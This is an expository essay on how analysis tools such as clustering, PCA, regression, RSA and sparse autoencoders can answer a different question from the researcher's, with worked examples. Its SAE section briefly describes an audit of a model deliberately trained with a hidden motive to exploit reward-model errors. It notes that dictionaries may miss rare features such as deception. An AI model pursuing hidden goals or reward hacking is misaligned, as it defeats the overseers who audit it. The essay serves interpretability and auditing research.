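# When an Analysis Tool Answers a Different Question from the One Asked

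## Analysis tools, their objectives and the questions put to them

Researchers who study AI systems depend on programs that sort, compress, score and search. Most of these programs work by optimisation, which means they compare many possible results and keep the one that makes some number as small or as large as possible. That number may not measure what the researcher wants to know, in which case the program can work perfectly and still answer a different question.

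In an invented example, a consumer office receives several thousand letters, half in French and half in German. Half are about late deliveries and half about wrong bills. An analyst who wants to know what types of complaint there are uses standard language software to turn each letter into a list of numbers. A clustering program then groups letters whose numbers are close together. The analyst asks for two groups and gets one of French letters and one of German letters. The computation contains no mistake, because language affects the numbers more than subject does, and the French letters are closer to each other than to the German ones. But the analyst wanted to separate the letters by type of complaint, and the program separated them by language, which was already obvious.

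Real text software behaves this way fairly often. *Steering beyond Language* (2026) used the language model LLaMA-2-7B to turn 1,500 sentences, each in eight languages, into numbers. The versions clustered by language, and in 36.2% of comparisons an unrelated sentence lay closer to the original than its translation did. *LANGSAE EDITING* (2026) reports strong separation by language in another multilingual model. But clustering doesn't always separate languages. In *Trilingual Topic Modeling of Sri Lankan Parliamentary Debates* (2026), clustering produced 30 broad topics, most of which mixed languages. The study attributes this to text software whose numbers follow meaning strongly enough. An analyst therefore can't tell from the name "clustering" whether a method will group texts by language or by topic.

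### The terms

An *objective* is the quantity a tool makes as small or as large as possible. Many clustering programs minimise the total squared distance between each item and the centre of its group. Suppose each of the invented letters is described by two numbers. The first is 5 or −5, depending on the letter's language, and the second is 1.5 or −1.5, depending on its subject. Grouping by language puts every letter at a squared distance of 1.5² = 2.25 from its group's centre, while grouping by subject puts it at 5² = 25. No other division into two groups gives a smaller total than the division by language, so the program returns that one.

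The *target quantity*, which statisticians call the *estimand*, is the number or object that would answer the researcher's question if it were known exactly. Here it is the division of the letters by subject. The *implicit target* is the result the tool's objective would lead it to with unlimited data, which may differ from the target quantity. Here it is the division by language, so adding another million letters would not make the tool divide them by subject.

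A tool's objective and the question put to it sometimes differ by a single symbol. *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (Zhang and Coston, 2026) discusses programs that help child-welfare workers decide which calls to investigate. X is what the agency knows about a child, and Y is whether someone reports the child again later. The worker needs E[Y(0) | X], the expected outcome *if nobody investigates*. A program that minimises prediction error on past records estimates E[Y | X], the expected outcome under whatever past workers decided. In a made-up example, workers investigated 80% of calls about one kind of family, and 10% of the investigated families and 40% of the others were reported again. The program would predict the average, 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 40% = 16%. If the choice of which of these families to investigate was effectively random, the risk the worker needs to know is 40%. The program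 would rate this kind of family as fairly safe because past investigations had lowered the average. Training it only on uninvestigated calls fixes this, provided that X includes everything relevant that influenced past decisions and that workers left some calls of every kind uninvestigated.

A neural network turns an input into an output through successive layers of arithmetic, and the lists of numbers it computes on the way are its *activations*. A *feature* is a property of the input that the network represents, often as a direction in its activations. If French text shifts the activations one way and German text shifts them the opposite way, language is a feature. *Variance* is the spread of the data, measured as the average squared distance from the mean. In the simplified letters, language contributes 25 to the variance and subject contributes 2.25, so a description that gives only the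 language reproduces about 92% of the total, which is its *variance explained*. The first *principal component* is the direction in which the data vary most, and each later one is the direction with the most remaining variance. For the letters, the first is language and the second is subject.

*Likelihood*, another common objective, is the probability that a proposed description gives to the observed data. If a coin lands heads seven times in ten, the description "heads 70% of the time" gives that result a probability of about 27%, and "a fair coin" gives it about 12%. A tool that maximises likelihood therefore returns "heads 70% of the time", even if the user only wanted to know whether the coin came from a particular mint.

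These quantities can differ greatly from what a researcher cares about. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a small network trained to output two features of its input, an easy one (a linear function) and a hard one (a highly nonlinear function). It computed both without error on new data. In the layer just before the output, the easy feature accounted for more than 50% of the variance and the hard one about 5%. A plot of the top principal components shows clear clusters for the easy feature and almost none for the hard one. A researcher who treated variance as a measure of importance would wrongly conclude that the network mostly ignores the hard feature. Training the hard feature first narrowed the gap, which suggests that the variance partly reflects the order in which the network learned the features.

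The same data can yield different findings under different objectives. *Different representation learning objectives recover distinct latent structures* (2026) compares two ways of condensing linked questionnaire data on teachers and children. An objective that rewarded agreement between the teacher and child data was better at recovering the link between teacher and child, while one that rewarded behavioural organisation gave clearer behavioural types.

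### Origins in statistics

Statisticians met this problem long before researchers began analysing neural networks. Hypothesis testing has two standard kinds of error, the false alarm and the missed effect. Kimball (1957), in *Errors of the Third Kind in Statistical Consulting*, added a third, "giving the right answer to the wrong problem", and drew most of his examples from his own experience.

In one of Kimball's examples, an engineer brings a statistician a list of particle sizes running from 25.6 down to 0.7 and asks for the mean and variance of the sizes. He explains that his method cannot detect anything smaller. The busy statistician hands him a paper on normal distributions with one end cut off, which would have been sound advice for a sample of sizes. But the engineer had let particles settle in a liquid, where each waiting time corresponds to a fixed diameter, and had measured the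 percentage of particles above each diameter, so he needed a different method. Kimball attributed such errors to poor communication, in which the client explains too little and the consultant asks too little. With software, there is no consultant to ask questions, and a clustering program accepts any table of numbers.

Tukey (1962), in *The Future of Data Analysis*, gave the idea its best-known form: "Far better an approximate answer to the right question" than an exact answer to the wrong one. He added that the right question is often vague, while the wrong one can always be made precise. A computer can only optimise a precise objective, so the method itself pulls analysts towards the wrong question. Tukey still accepted optimisation, and saw the danger in taking the optimum too seriously. Calculus students work out which container holds the most for the least surface, he pointed out, and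 nobody complains that milk bottles are neither spheres nor cylinders.

Modern guidance is stricter. Lundberg, Johnson and Stewart (2021), in *What Is Your Estimand?*, ask that every quantitative study in sociology state its target quantity, or estimand, precisely, and link its theory, evidence and method of estimation to that statement. Drug regulators had already agreed on much the same rule. The FDA's *E9(R1) Statistical Principles for Clinical Trials* (2021), which adopts an international text of 2019, requires a trial team to define the aim of the trial first, then the estimand, then the method. One reason is that patients stop taking a drug or add another. The effect of assigning someone to a drug, whatever happens afterwards, differs from the effect of the drug on people who keep taking it, and if the team does not choose between them, its software will determine which one it estimates.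 A draft of the international text, summarised in *New ICH E9 Addendum reaches Step 2b of the ICH Process*, warned that the choice of method should not determine the estimand, and with it the scientific question.

Tukey complained that many statisticians could not begin without a model and a parameter to estimate. He thought progress could also come from starting with the tool and looking for its implicit target, by taking some function of the data and asking what it may "reasonably be regarded as estimating". This seems right for exploratory work, because a researcher looking for unknown structure in a network cannot name it in advance. But once the result becomes a claim, the researcher has to say which quantity the claim is about, even if they did not name one at the start.

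A recent study by Zhang and Coston suggests that stating the target makes a practical difference. They asked 11 language models from OpenAI and Anthropic to write prediction programs for child welfare, healthcare and employment. Without guidance, the five newest models produced code aimed at the right quantity in 23% of child-welfare responses and 2% of healthcare responses; the six older models never did so in either field. When the request named the target, the assumption behind it and the procedure, the rate across the study reached 99–100%. That result mostly measures how well the models follow instructions, since such a request leaves little to decide. The more informative result is that the newest models nearly always aimed at the right quantity when given only a plain description of the intervention and of how the predictions would be used.

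### Noise, biased data and Goodhart's law

More data reduces noise, the accidental variation between one sample and the next, but it does not fix a mismatch between a tool's objective and the question asked. It can make the mismatch worse by putting a narrow error bar around the wrong number. Even the error bar depends on the question. NIST (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, notes that a model's score on a benchmark, a fixed set of test questions, can estimate its accuracy on those questions or on the wider population of similar ones. Repeated runs will make the first estimate precise, but they cannot remove the uncertainty in the second that comes from having only those questions. Two models may differ clearly on the benchmark's questions without differing clearly on the wider population.

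An error that persists with more data is not necessarily a mismatch. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a critique of methods for explaining neural networks, distinguishes mismatch from sampling error, from cases where no explanation of the permitted kind fits well, and from cases where several incompatible explanations fit equally well. In its example of a mismatch, a researcher shows that a concept can be read off a network's activations and then reports that the network computes the concept.

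Data are biased when there is a fault in the records or in who was included in them. Bulbulia (2024), in *Methods in causal inference. Part 3*, gives the examples of a birthday entered a day late and a study meant for the general population that recruits first-year psychology students. Better records or better recruitment would fix these problems. The invented letters have no such fault, since every one is genuine and both languages are fully represented. It is not always so clear whether the data are at fault. Zhang and Coston describe a widely used healthcare program that predicted spending as a stand-in for medical need. Its cost predictions looked accurate for both Black and White patients, yet at the same risk score the Black patients were considerably sicker. Cleaning the cost records would not have helped those patients, whether one calls spending a faulty measurement of need, as Zhang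 and Coston do, or a correct measurement of the wrong thing.

Goodhart's law is Charles Goodhart's 1975 observation that a statistical pattern tends to break down once somebody puts pressure on it "for control purposes", as *Embedded Agency* (2019) quotes him. When the authorities judge a school by test scores, it starts to teach to the test, and the scores stop tracking what the pupils know. Clustering the letters, by contrast, did not change them.

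That contrast needs a qualification, because two of the four mechanisms of Goodhart's law that the researchers David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguish require no reaction from anybody. In one, the measure and the goal correlate imperfectly, as height and skill do when basketball players are chosen by height alone, the example in *Embedded Agency*. In the other, a correlation that holds over the ordinary range can fail at the extremes. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) uses a simple model, measure = goal + discrepancy. Whoever picks the cases with the highest measure also picks cases with a large discrepancy. If the discrepancies are normally distributed, the damage is slight. If extreme discrepancies are common enough compared with extreme values of the goal, then among the top cases a higher measure goes with a *lower* value of the goal. Tools that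 search hard for extreme cases are vulnerable to this, and there the two problems overlap. Still, Goodhart's law starts from a measure that was once a good guide, whereas the distances between the letters were a poor guide to complaints before anyone optimised anything.

### Why the error is silent

A program that has found its optimum stops normally and prints no warning. Its score is high because the score measures success at the program's objective. In the letters case, the division by language explains 92% of the variance and the division by subject about 8%, so an analyst who tried both and kept the one with the better score would discard the right answer. The output also has the form the analyst expected. The analyst asked for two types of complaint and got two groups, and if late deliveries were more common in the French-speaking region, "delivery complaints" would even seem a fair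 label for the French letters.

Kimball's cases were discovered by luck. The engineer went back to the statistician only because one of his results fell far outside a printed table. Another client received, by telephone, a test for comparing two correlations that was valid only if they were independent. They were not, but the calculation could still be completed, and the mistake was found when the client and the statistician happened to talk at a seminar. As Kimball remarked, only corrected errors of this kind become known, so nobody can say how many there are.

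Human review is a weaker safeguard than it seems. Zhang and Coston cite a study by Anthropic in which 92% of expert analysts chose the outcome measure that their AI assistant had been randomly instructed to favour. In their own experiment, when the newest models were given no guidance, 86 of their 150 child-welfare responses mentioned in the accompanying text that past decisions affect outcomes but did not account for this in the code. An analyst who ran the code without reading the text would have missed the warning.

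Neither the score nor the look of the output reveals the mismatch, so the researcher has to start before running the tool. The researcher writes down the target quantity, derives from the tool's objective what it would return with unlimited data, and compares the two. The derivation is different for sparse autoencoders (which rebuild a network's activations from a few entries in a learned dictionary), comparisons between two models, methods for finding what a model represents as true, benchmark scores and automated attacks. The researcher then tries the tool on cases where the answer is already known, and after that tests the finding with a method that has a different objective. If the mismatch is real, the researcher can change the tool, the data or the claim. The analyst with the letters could subtract the average French letter from every French one and the average German letter from every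 German one, and cluster again. This would remove language from the numbers, and the two groups would be deliveries and bills.

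## Working out which question a tool answers

To compare a tool's implicit target with the target quantity, the researcher writes the question as a quantity, writes down the tool's objective, works out which result would optimise that objective with unlimited data, and states the conditions under which that result matches the quantity. The algebra for finding the optimum often fits in a few lines, and a toy case with two groups or two features is usually enough to show where the result and the quantity differ.

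### From a loss to its implicit target

In statistics, a *loss* is an objective that a tool minimizes. Suppose a program describes a list of outcomes Y by a single number c, and its loss is the average squared error, E[(Y − c)²]. This expands to E[Y²] − 2cE[Y] + c², which is smallest when c = E[Y], so the implicit target is the mean. If the loss is the average absolute error, E|Y − c|, the implicit target is the median, because moving c towards the side where more than half of the outcomes lie lowers the loss. For the outcomes 0, 0 and 9, the squared-error program returns 3 and the absolute-error program returns 0. Someone budgeting for many such cases needs the 3, but someone who wants to know what happens in most cases needs the 0. If the outcomes are symmetric, both losses give the same answer.

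The choice of error measure can matter a good deal when the outcomes are lopsided. *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2009) simulates 100,000 days of a very volatile asset and three people forecasting its value. One knew the process behind the values and forecast the true mean for each day. Another always forecast 5, and the third always forecast 0.05. The informed forecaster easily had the lowest squared error, at 5.07, against 22.73 for the constant 5 and 7.61 for the constant 0.05. By absolute error, the constant 0.05 came out slightly ahead of the informed forecaster, 0.96 to 0.97. When each error was divided by the forecast, the constant 5 won. The informed forecaster did worse than expected on absolute error because the best forecast under that measure is the median, which for this asset is only 0.455 times the mean. Forecasting medians from the same knowledge gave an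 absolute error of 0.86, the lowest of all.

Gneiting also points out that some quantities have no matching loss function of this kind. One is conditional value-at-risk, a measure widely used by banks, which is the average loss in, say, the worst 5% of cases. A researcher who wants to estimate such a quantity can't do it just by picking a better score.

A program that looks for a mean can reach it exactly. Many tools instead choose from a restricted family of descriptions, none of which is true, and then it is less obvious where they end up. White (1982), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Misspecified Models*, worked this out for likelihood, building on earlier results by Berk and Huber. A model is *misspecified* if no member of its family matches the process that produced the data. Let g be the true distribution and f a candidate. With unlimited data, the average log-likelihood of f is

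E[log f(X)] = E[log g(X)] − D(g‖f),

where the averages are over data from g. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if f and g are the same and positive otherwise. The first term on the right does not depend on f, so maximising the likelihood means minimising the divergence. Lecture notes from Stanford give this short derivation and add a condition, that a single candidate has the smallest divergence.

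The fit therefore settles on a definite result even when the model is wrong, but that result may not be what the researcher wanted. In White's words, it "may or may not be consistent for particular parameters of interest", where *consistent* means that it approaches the right value as the data grow. In the invented letters to the consumer office, the number for language was 5 or −5. An analyst who fits a single bell curve to that number by maximum likelihood gets a curve with mean 0 and variance 25. The mean is correct as the average over all letters but useless as a description of a typical letter, since no letter is near 0. The statistician Cosma Shalizi, reviewing a later book by White, describes such a limit as the "best approximation to the truth", but "best" here means lowest divergence, and the researcher's question need not be about divergence.

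White found too that the standard significance tests become invalid under misspecification, and gave replacements along with tests for detecting it.

A wrong model's answer also depends on where the inputs lie. *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) fits a straight line to data in which y is x² plus noise. The best line has slope 0 if x is spread evenly between −1 and 1, slope 1 if x is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and slope −1 if x is spread evenly between −1 and 0. Each slope is the correct optimum for its range, even though the relationship between x and y is the same in all three cases. *Models as Approximations II* (2016) defines a fit as well specified when its target does not depend on the distribution of the inputs.

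One quick check is to run the tool again on a different mix of inputs. If the answer changes by more than noise would explain, it depends partly on the mix. An unchanged answer is weaker evidence that it doesn't, because a wrong line can look nearly right over a narrow range, as *Models as Approximations I* (2014) notes.

### Regression and the average effect

Suppose a researcher wants the average effect of a treatment on everyone in two equally large groups, A and B. The treatment does nothing in A and raises the outcome by 10 in B, so the average effect is 5. Half of the people in A and 10% of those in B receive the treatment, chosen at random within each group.

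The researcher runs an ordinary least squares regression that controls for group. It predicts each person's outcome from a baseline for the group plus one treatment effect, τ, shared by both groups, and minimises the squared error. Once the baselines take their best values, the part of the loss that depends on τ is

½ × 0.25 × (τ − 0)² + ½ × 0.09 × (τ − 10)².

The halves are the group sizes. The factors 0.25 and 0.09 are p(1 − p), where p is the share of the group that receives the treatment, and they measure how much treatment varies within it (0.5 × 0.5 in A, 0.1 × 0.9 in B). The minimum is at

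τ = (0.25 × 0 + 0.09 × 10) / (0.25 + 0.09) ≈ 2.65.

The true average of 5 gives a loss of 4.25 and the wrong answer of 2.65 gives 3.31.

Angrist (1998) set out this weighting in *Estimating the Labor Market Impact of Voluntary Military Service*, a study of how service affected the later earnings of people who had applied to join the US forces. Angrist wanted to estimate the average effect on those who served. If two groups are of equal size and 90% of one and 50% of the other serve, that average gives the groups weights of 64% and 36%, while regression gives them 26% and 74%. In groups A and B, the average effect on the treated is about 1.67, so the regression's 2.65 is neither that effect nor the average effect for everybody. Least squares gives more weight to effects that the data estimate more precisely, as Słoczyński explains in the online appendix to a 2020 paper. The effect in B is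 estimated less precisely than the effect in A because only one person in ten in B is treated.

The fourth step is to say when the regression would be right. Poirier and Słoczyński (2024) show in *Quantifying the Internal Validity of Weighted Estimands* that the regression returns the average effect if and only if its weights are uncorrelated with the effects. This holds if the effect is the same in both groups or if the same share of each group is treated.

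They also show how to calculate the largest share of the population whose average effect the regression must equal, whatever the effects are. This share is the average weight divided by the largest weight, here 0.17 / 0.25 = 68%. The regression's 2.65 is the average effect for all of A and 36% of B. If the researcher knows only that effects lie between 0 and 10, the average effect for the whole population could be anything from 1.8 to 5. Calculating the share requires no outcome data, so a researcher can do it before seeing any results.

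*Interpreting OLS Estimands When Treatment Effects Are Heterogeneous* (Słoczyński, 2020) reports a much larger gap in a well-known study of an American job-training programme. Regression put the programme's effect on yearly earnings at +$794. Estimated separately, the effect was +$796 for participants and −$4,996 for the comparison group, which came from a general population survey. The average over everyone was −$4,930. Only 1.1% of the sample had taken part, yet the regression's answer was almost entirely the effect on them. The −$4,930 is shaky because it extends the results of a small and very poor group to people in different circumstances. Another version of the calculation, in the online appendix, gives −$6,751. But the example shows that the regression's answer can have the opposite sign from the average it seems to report. Słoczyński's explanation is that least squares is best at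 predicting "what is", while an average effect concerns "what would be" if other people were treated.

Some of these mismatches do no damage. In Angrist's data, regression and the alternatives gave broadly similar results. When the results differ, a simple fix is to estimate an effect for each group and average the effects, weighted by group size. For A and B, this gives 5.

### Variance and importance

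Researchers who study a network's activations often begin with the first few principal components and treat them as the network's most important features. Their question is usually about the network's behaviour, and one way to quantify it is to ask which feature would change the output most if removed.

Suppose a layer represents two features along separate directions. The easy feature is either 3 or −3, the hard one is either 1 or −1, and all four combinations are equally common. The next layer multiplies the easy feature by 1 and the hard one by 5, then adds the results. The hard feature therefore affects the output more, moving it by 5 in either direction, while the easy one moves it by 3.

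The variance along a direction at an angle θ to the easy feature is 9cos²θ + sin²θ, which has its maximum of 9 at θ = 0. The first principal component is therefore the easy feature, which accounts for 90% of the total variance of 10, so the two answers differ.

Rescaling can change a feature's variance without changing the network's behaviour. If we multiply the hard feature by 4, so that it takes the values 4 and −4, and divide its weight in the next layer by 4, from 5 to 1.25, the product is still 5 or −5 and the network gives the same output for every input. But the hard feature now has a variance of 16 out of 25, or 64%, which makes it the first component. Since the finding reversed while behaviour stayed the same, a researcher cannot tell from the variance of the activations alone what matters to behaviour.

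*Representational similarity analysis* (RSA), which neuroscientists developed to compare brains and models, has the same weakness. The activations of two networks can't be compared directly because their units don't correspond, so RSA compares distances between inputs. The researcher measures how far apart each pair of inputs is in each network's activations, then correlates the two lists of distances. A high correlation means that inputs close together in one network tend to be close together in the other.

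In the original layer, the squared distance between two inputs that differ only in the easy feature is 6² = 36, and between two that differ only in the hard feature it is 2² = 4. The table compares both versions of the layer with two networks, one that represents only the easy feature and one that represents only the hard feature.

| Version of the layer | Variance from the easy feature | Variance from the hard feature | RSA correlation with an easy-only network | RSA correlation with a hard-only network |
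|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 90% | 10% | 0.99 | −0.41 |
| Hard direction × 4, its next weight ÷ 4 | 36% | 64% | 0.07 | 0.83 |

An analyst would conclude that the original network computes almost nothing except the easy feature and that the rescaled one mostly computes the hard feature, even though the two networks behave identically.

This freedom is quite general. *Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) analyses two-layer networks with no nonlinear steps, where any invertible transformation of the hidden layer leaves the output unchanged if the next layer undoes it. In networks of rectified linear units, which pass positive numbers on and replace negative ones with zero, scaling a unit up by a positive factor and its outgoing weights down by the same factor also leaves the output unchanged. Braun and colleagues altered a network that recognises handwritten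 digits until its hidden activations, plotted together, formed a picture of two elephants, without changing how it classified the training images.

Braun and colleagues give a possible reason why real training does not produce elephants. Random errors in a weight do more harm when the activation it multiplies is large. In the example, an error in the hard feature's outgoing weight has four times the effect after the rescaling. For the two-layer networks, Braun and colleagues proved that the solutions most robust to such errors all have the same pattern of similarities, which the task determines. Solutions with small weights also have a fixed pattern, though it can be a different one. RSA scores between networks of these kinds stayed constant across equivalent solutions. When networks were not constrained in either way, the scores fluctuated unpredictably, even between networks computing the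 same function. So RSA can be informative about function, but only if something has restricted the networks to comparable solutions. Requiring networks to resist noise in the inputs or perform well on new data did not impose that restriction.

### The network with an easy and a hard feature

The rescaled layer is an artificial example, so it doesn't show whether ordinary training ever makes variance misleading. The best-known evidence that it does is the small network whose easy feature had about ten times the variance of its hard one. The experiments come from *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (Lampinen, Chan and Hermann, 2024), and *Representation biases*, by Lampinen and colleagues, presents them as a warning to neuroscientists.

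The network received 32 inputs, each 0 or 1. The easy feature was the value of one input. The hard feature was whether the sum of four other inputs was odd, and the remaining inputs were noise. Each feature had its own output, and the last layer performed the same yes-or-no classification for both. To measure variance explained, the researchers predicted the activations from a feature's value and calculated the share of the activations' variation that the prediction reproduced on new inputs. The easy feature's share kept growing long after the network had learned that feature, especially while the network was learning the hard one.

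Looking at single units does not avoid the problem. Most units responded to the easy feature, and even in units that carried information about the hard feature, the easy feature usually explained more of the activity.

Lampinen and colleagues also used RSA to compare a network trained on both features with networks trained on only one. It looked very similar to the easy-only networks and very different from the hard-only ones, as in the invented example. The hard-only networks did not even look much like each other, although they had learned the same task. When each network learned several features, those with only hard tasks resembled each other less than they resembled networks computing easier functions of the same inputs. A researcher using RSA to find networks that compute the same function would have paired the wrong ones. Switching the distance measure to cosine similarity, which ignores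 the length of the activation vectors, gave similar results.

Most of the gap comes from the order in which the features are learned and from the different ways a network can compute a nonlinear feature. Reversing the order of learning did not close the gap completely. A network can compute "exactly one of X and Y is true", for instance, as "X or Y, but not both" or as "X without Y, or Y without X", and the intermediate steps leave different patterns in the activations. Measuring only the final yes or no misses some of that activity, so the researchers measured the variance explained by every possible combination of the four relevant inputs. A large gap remained when both features were trained together, but when the hard feature was trained first, the gap disappeared and in some cases reversed slightly.

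Properties unrelated to difficulty also affected how much variance a feature explained. Features present in 10% of the training examples explained less variance than equally difficult ones present in 50%. In transformers, the type of network behind language models, features that had to appear earlier in the output generally explained more variance just before the output.

A researcher can't correct for all this by assuming that easy features are overstated. In one set of image experiments, a common design called a ResNet represented shape most strongly, although colour was easier to learn. Some small networks slightly favoured the hard feature after very long training with a particular combination of methods. The networks were small and the data artificial, so the researchers knew the right answer. They cite compatible results from a larger image model, but the size and direction of the effect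 in a large language model are still unknown.

Lampinen and colleagues ask whether "bias" is the right word, since the features do differ and the differences have consequences. When the 2024 team pushed the activations along one feature's direction, they could flip the network's answer on that feature without affecting the other, and the hard feature needed a much smaller push. They also trained new classifiers on the activations, using a label that both features predicted equally well. When the features predicted the label reliably, the classifiers relied more on the easier one. Variance is thus a good guide to how hard a feature is to disturb and to what later training will pick up. Lampinen and colleagues are sympathetic to the objection, but reply that the differences still bias what researchers infer from PCA or RSA, whatever one calls them. That reply seems right, since the variance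 figures themselves are accurate.

The authors doubt that a better measure could ignore variance altogether, because many directions in the activations are noise. In the small network, all but two dimensions of the last hidden layer are irrelevant to behaviour, so a measure that treated every direction equally would mostly reflect the irrelevant ones. The authors also stress that the network does use the strong features PCA found. The error would be to report those features as everything the network uses.

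### Three ways a mismatch arises

The cases so far involve three different mechanisms. It is worth working out which is present, because they call for different repairs.

Many losses weight signals by their size or frequency. If a feature takes one value in a share p of the inputs and a second value in the rest, and the two values differ by d, its variance is d²p(1 − p). The easy feature in the invented layer has d = 6 and p = 0.5, so its variance is 9. If it took the value 3 in only 2% of inputs, its variance would be about 0.7, and the hard feature would become the first component without any change to the network. The same factor, p(1 − p), reduced group B's influence on the regression. Lampinen and colleagues expect sparse autoencoders to have a similar bias, since they also minimise squared error. The researcher can rescale the signals or rebalance the inputs, but has to justify the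 new weights by the question being asked.

Sometimes many results get the same score under the loss, and something else determines which one the tool returns. Suppose both features in the layer took the values 3 and −3. The variance along any direction would be 9cos²θ + 9sin²θ = 9, so every direction in the plane would be an equally good first component. The program would still return one, determined by random variation in the sample, and it might be an even mixture of the two features. Here the derivation yields a set of results instead of a single implicit target, and the condition in the Stanford notes fails. The problem is more serious for the consistency loss that some researchers use to find what a model represents as true, because any feature can provably reach the optimum. More data of the same kind will not break such a tie. The researcher has to add a requirement that does, or at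 least run the tool several times from different starting points and see how much the answer varies.

In other cases a tool has limited capacity, and some signals crowd out others. When Lampinen and colleagues kept only the top two principal components of their network's activations, the network still identified the easy feature perfectly, but its accuracy on the hard one stayed at chance until they kept at least four. Giving the network more easy features to learn pushed the hard feature into even later components. A crosscoder, a tool for comparing two models, is similarly limited by the number of entries in its dictionary. The natural test in these cases is to increase the capacity and see whether something new appears.

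The mechanisms combine when a tool has to leave something out, because its weights then determine what it omits. The unequal weights in the regression on groups A and B caused a problem only because the regression fitted a single effect to both groups. With a separate effect for each group, the estimates would have been 0 and 10 whatever the weights. Likewise, a researcher who examined every principal component of the invented layer would find both features, and the unequal variances would affect only the order of the components.

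### A form for any tool

A researcher can put the procedure on one page and fill it in before running the tool. The most important entry is the last, which names a case where the tool should give a different answer from the correct one. Running that case tests whether the derivation was right. If nobody can name such a case, either the two quantities are the same or the researcher does not yet understand the tool. When the objective is too complicated to solve on paper, as it is for most tools that are themselves neural networks, solving the case of two features and a budget of one usually gives a usable prediction.

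| Entry | Regression with a control for group | First principal component |
|---|---|---|
| The question, as a quantity | The average effect over everybody in both groups | The feature whose removal would change the output most |
| The tool's objective | Least squared error in predicting outcomes, with one effect for both groups | Most variance along a single direction |
| The optimum with unlimited data | The groups' effects, weighted by group size × p(1 − p) | The direction with the most variance, or any of several if they tie |
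| When the two agree | The weights are uncorrelated with the effects, for example because both groups have the same share treated | The feature with the most variance also moves the output most |
| What could cause a mismatch | Unequal weights and a budget of one effect | Unequal weights, ties, and a budget of one direction |
| Where the answers should part | Treat 50% of A and 10% of B: the average effect is 5 and the regression returns 2.65 | Multiply the hard direction by 4 and divide its next weight by 4: the output stays the same and the first component changes |

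## Finding the concepts inside one model

A researcher who starts to study a language model often wants a list of the concepts it uses. More precisely, they want the set of features that affect the model's output and each feature's direction in the activations. The standard tool for this is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), which Lampinen and colleagues expected to favour strong features.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

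A language model reads text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and each layer computes a list of numbers x, called activations, for every token. The researcher collects these activations for millions of tokens and trains the SAE to compress and rebuild them, leaving the model unchanged.

The *encoder* gives each dictionary entry a score z, which is a weighted sum of the numbers in x plus an offset, and replaces negative scores with zero. A *sparsity rule* then keeps most scores at or near zero. The TopK rule keeps only the k highest scores. The alternative is to charge for every unit of score. The *dictionary* holds a direction d of length 1 for each entry, and the decoder rebuilds the activation by multiplying each direction by its score and adding the results to a constant c:

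x̂ = c + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + …

The *reconstruction loss* is the squared distance between x and x̂. Training adjusts the encoder and the dictionary to minimise the average of

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + …),

where λ is the charge per unit of score, known as the L1 penalty. Under TopK, λ is zero.

*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) uses activations of 768 numbers from the small language model GPT-2 and a dictionary of 3,072 entries, at most 64 of which are active at once. To find out what an entry stands for, researchers look at the inputs that activate it most, or change the model's activations along the entry's direction and observe the effect (*Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models*, 2026).

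Dictionary learning implicitly targets only the dictionary with the lowest average loss, and the loss has no term for the model's output or for what a researcher would find important. Researchers hope that the most compact description of an activation is also the one in terms of the model's own features.

### Frequency times squared size

Suppose a feature moves the activation a distance s along its own direction on a share p of tokens. Without an entry for that feature, each occurrence adds about s² to the squared error, so adding an entry reduces the average squared error per token by roughly p × s². For small p, this matches the earlier variance formula d²p(1 − p), with d = s.

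A feature of size 2 that occurs on 1% of tokens is therefore worth 0.01 × 4 = 0.04. A feature of size 10 that occurs on one token in 100,000 is worth 0.00001 × 100 = 0.001. If the dictionary has room for only one of them, training keeps the common feature, although the rare one is five times as strong when it occurs. The rare feature would need a size of about 63 to match the common one. If the common feature marks dates and the rare one marks an intention to deceive the user, the dictionary includes the feature for dates and omits the one for deception.

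Real dictionaries tend to learn common concepts first. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) reports that Templeton and colleagues looked for chemical elements, cities, animals and foods in SAEs of different sizes, and found that how often a concept occurred predicted whether an SAE had learned it.

An audit can depend on a rare concept. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) had AI agents investigate a version of Claude with a hidden motive. Other researchers had trained it to exploit known errors in reward models, the programs that grade a model's answers during training. An SAE trained on ordinary text gave the agents entries for particular habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but not for the idea of reward-model bias that linked them.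 In an earlier study by Bricken and colleagues, agents succeeded only when the SAE's training text included the documents that had taught the model about these errors.

Adding relevant text is therefore one way to fix this. If the added text makes the rare feature in the example occur on one token in 1,000, the feature's value rises from 0.001 to 0.1, which is higher than the common feature's value. But to choose that text, the researcher already has to suspect the concept is there.

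### Massive activations

A feature can also dominate because of its size. *Massive activations* are extremely large values that many language models produce in a few dimensions at a few tokens, often the first one in a text. They can be almost the same regardless of the text. Attention is the mechanism that moves information between tokens, and models use massive activations to create "attention sinks", tokens that attract much of that attention.

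Delisle and Tan measured the consequences in ten models. In the middle layers, the first principal component accounted for 70–99.9% of the variance. Let w₁ be that share, and let U be the share of variance that an SAE leaves unexplained. The first component and the rest are perpendicular, so their squared errors add up:

U(total) = w₁ × U(first component) + (1 − w₁) × U(rest).

The SAEs rebuilt the first component almost perfectly, which makes the first term negligible, so

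U(rest) ≈ U(total) / (1 − w₁).

When the first component holds 99% of the variance (w₁ = 0.99), the factor 1/(1 − w₁) is 100. A dictionary that explains 99.8% of the total variance leaves 0.2% unexplained, which is 20% of the variance outside the first component. A dictionary that captured only the first component would score 99%.

The formula matched the measured ratios to within 0.2%. The table gives the results for four of the models. The last column is for SAEs trained with the first component set aside.

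| Model | First component's share of variance | Total variance explained | Rest explained | Rest explained, first component set aside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.89% | 99.96% | 67.0% | 78.2% |
| GPT-2 | 96.85% | 99.56% | 85.9% | 86.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.74% | 99.17% | 74.5% | 75.7% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 69.29% | 93.33% | 78.3% | 78.5% |

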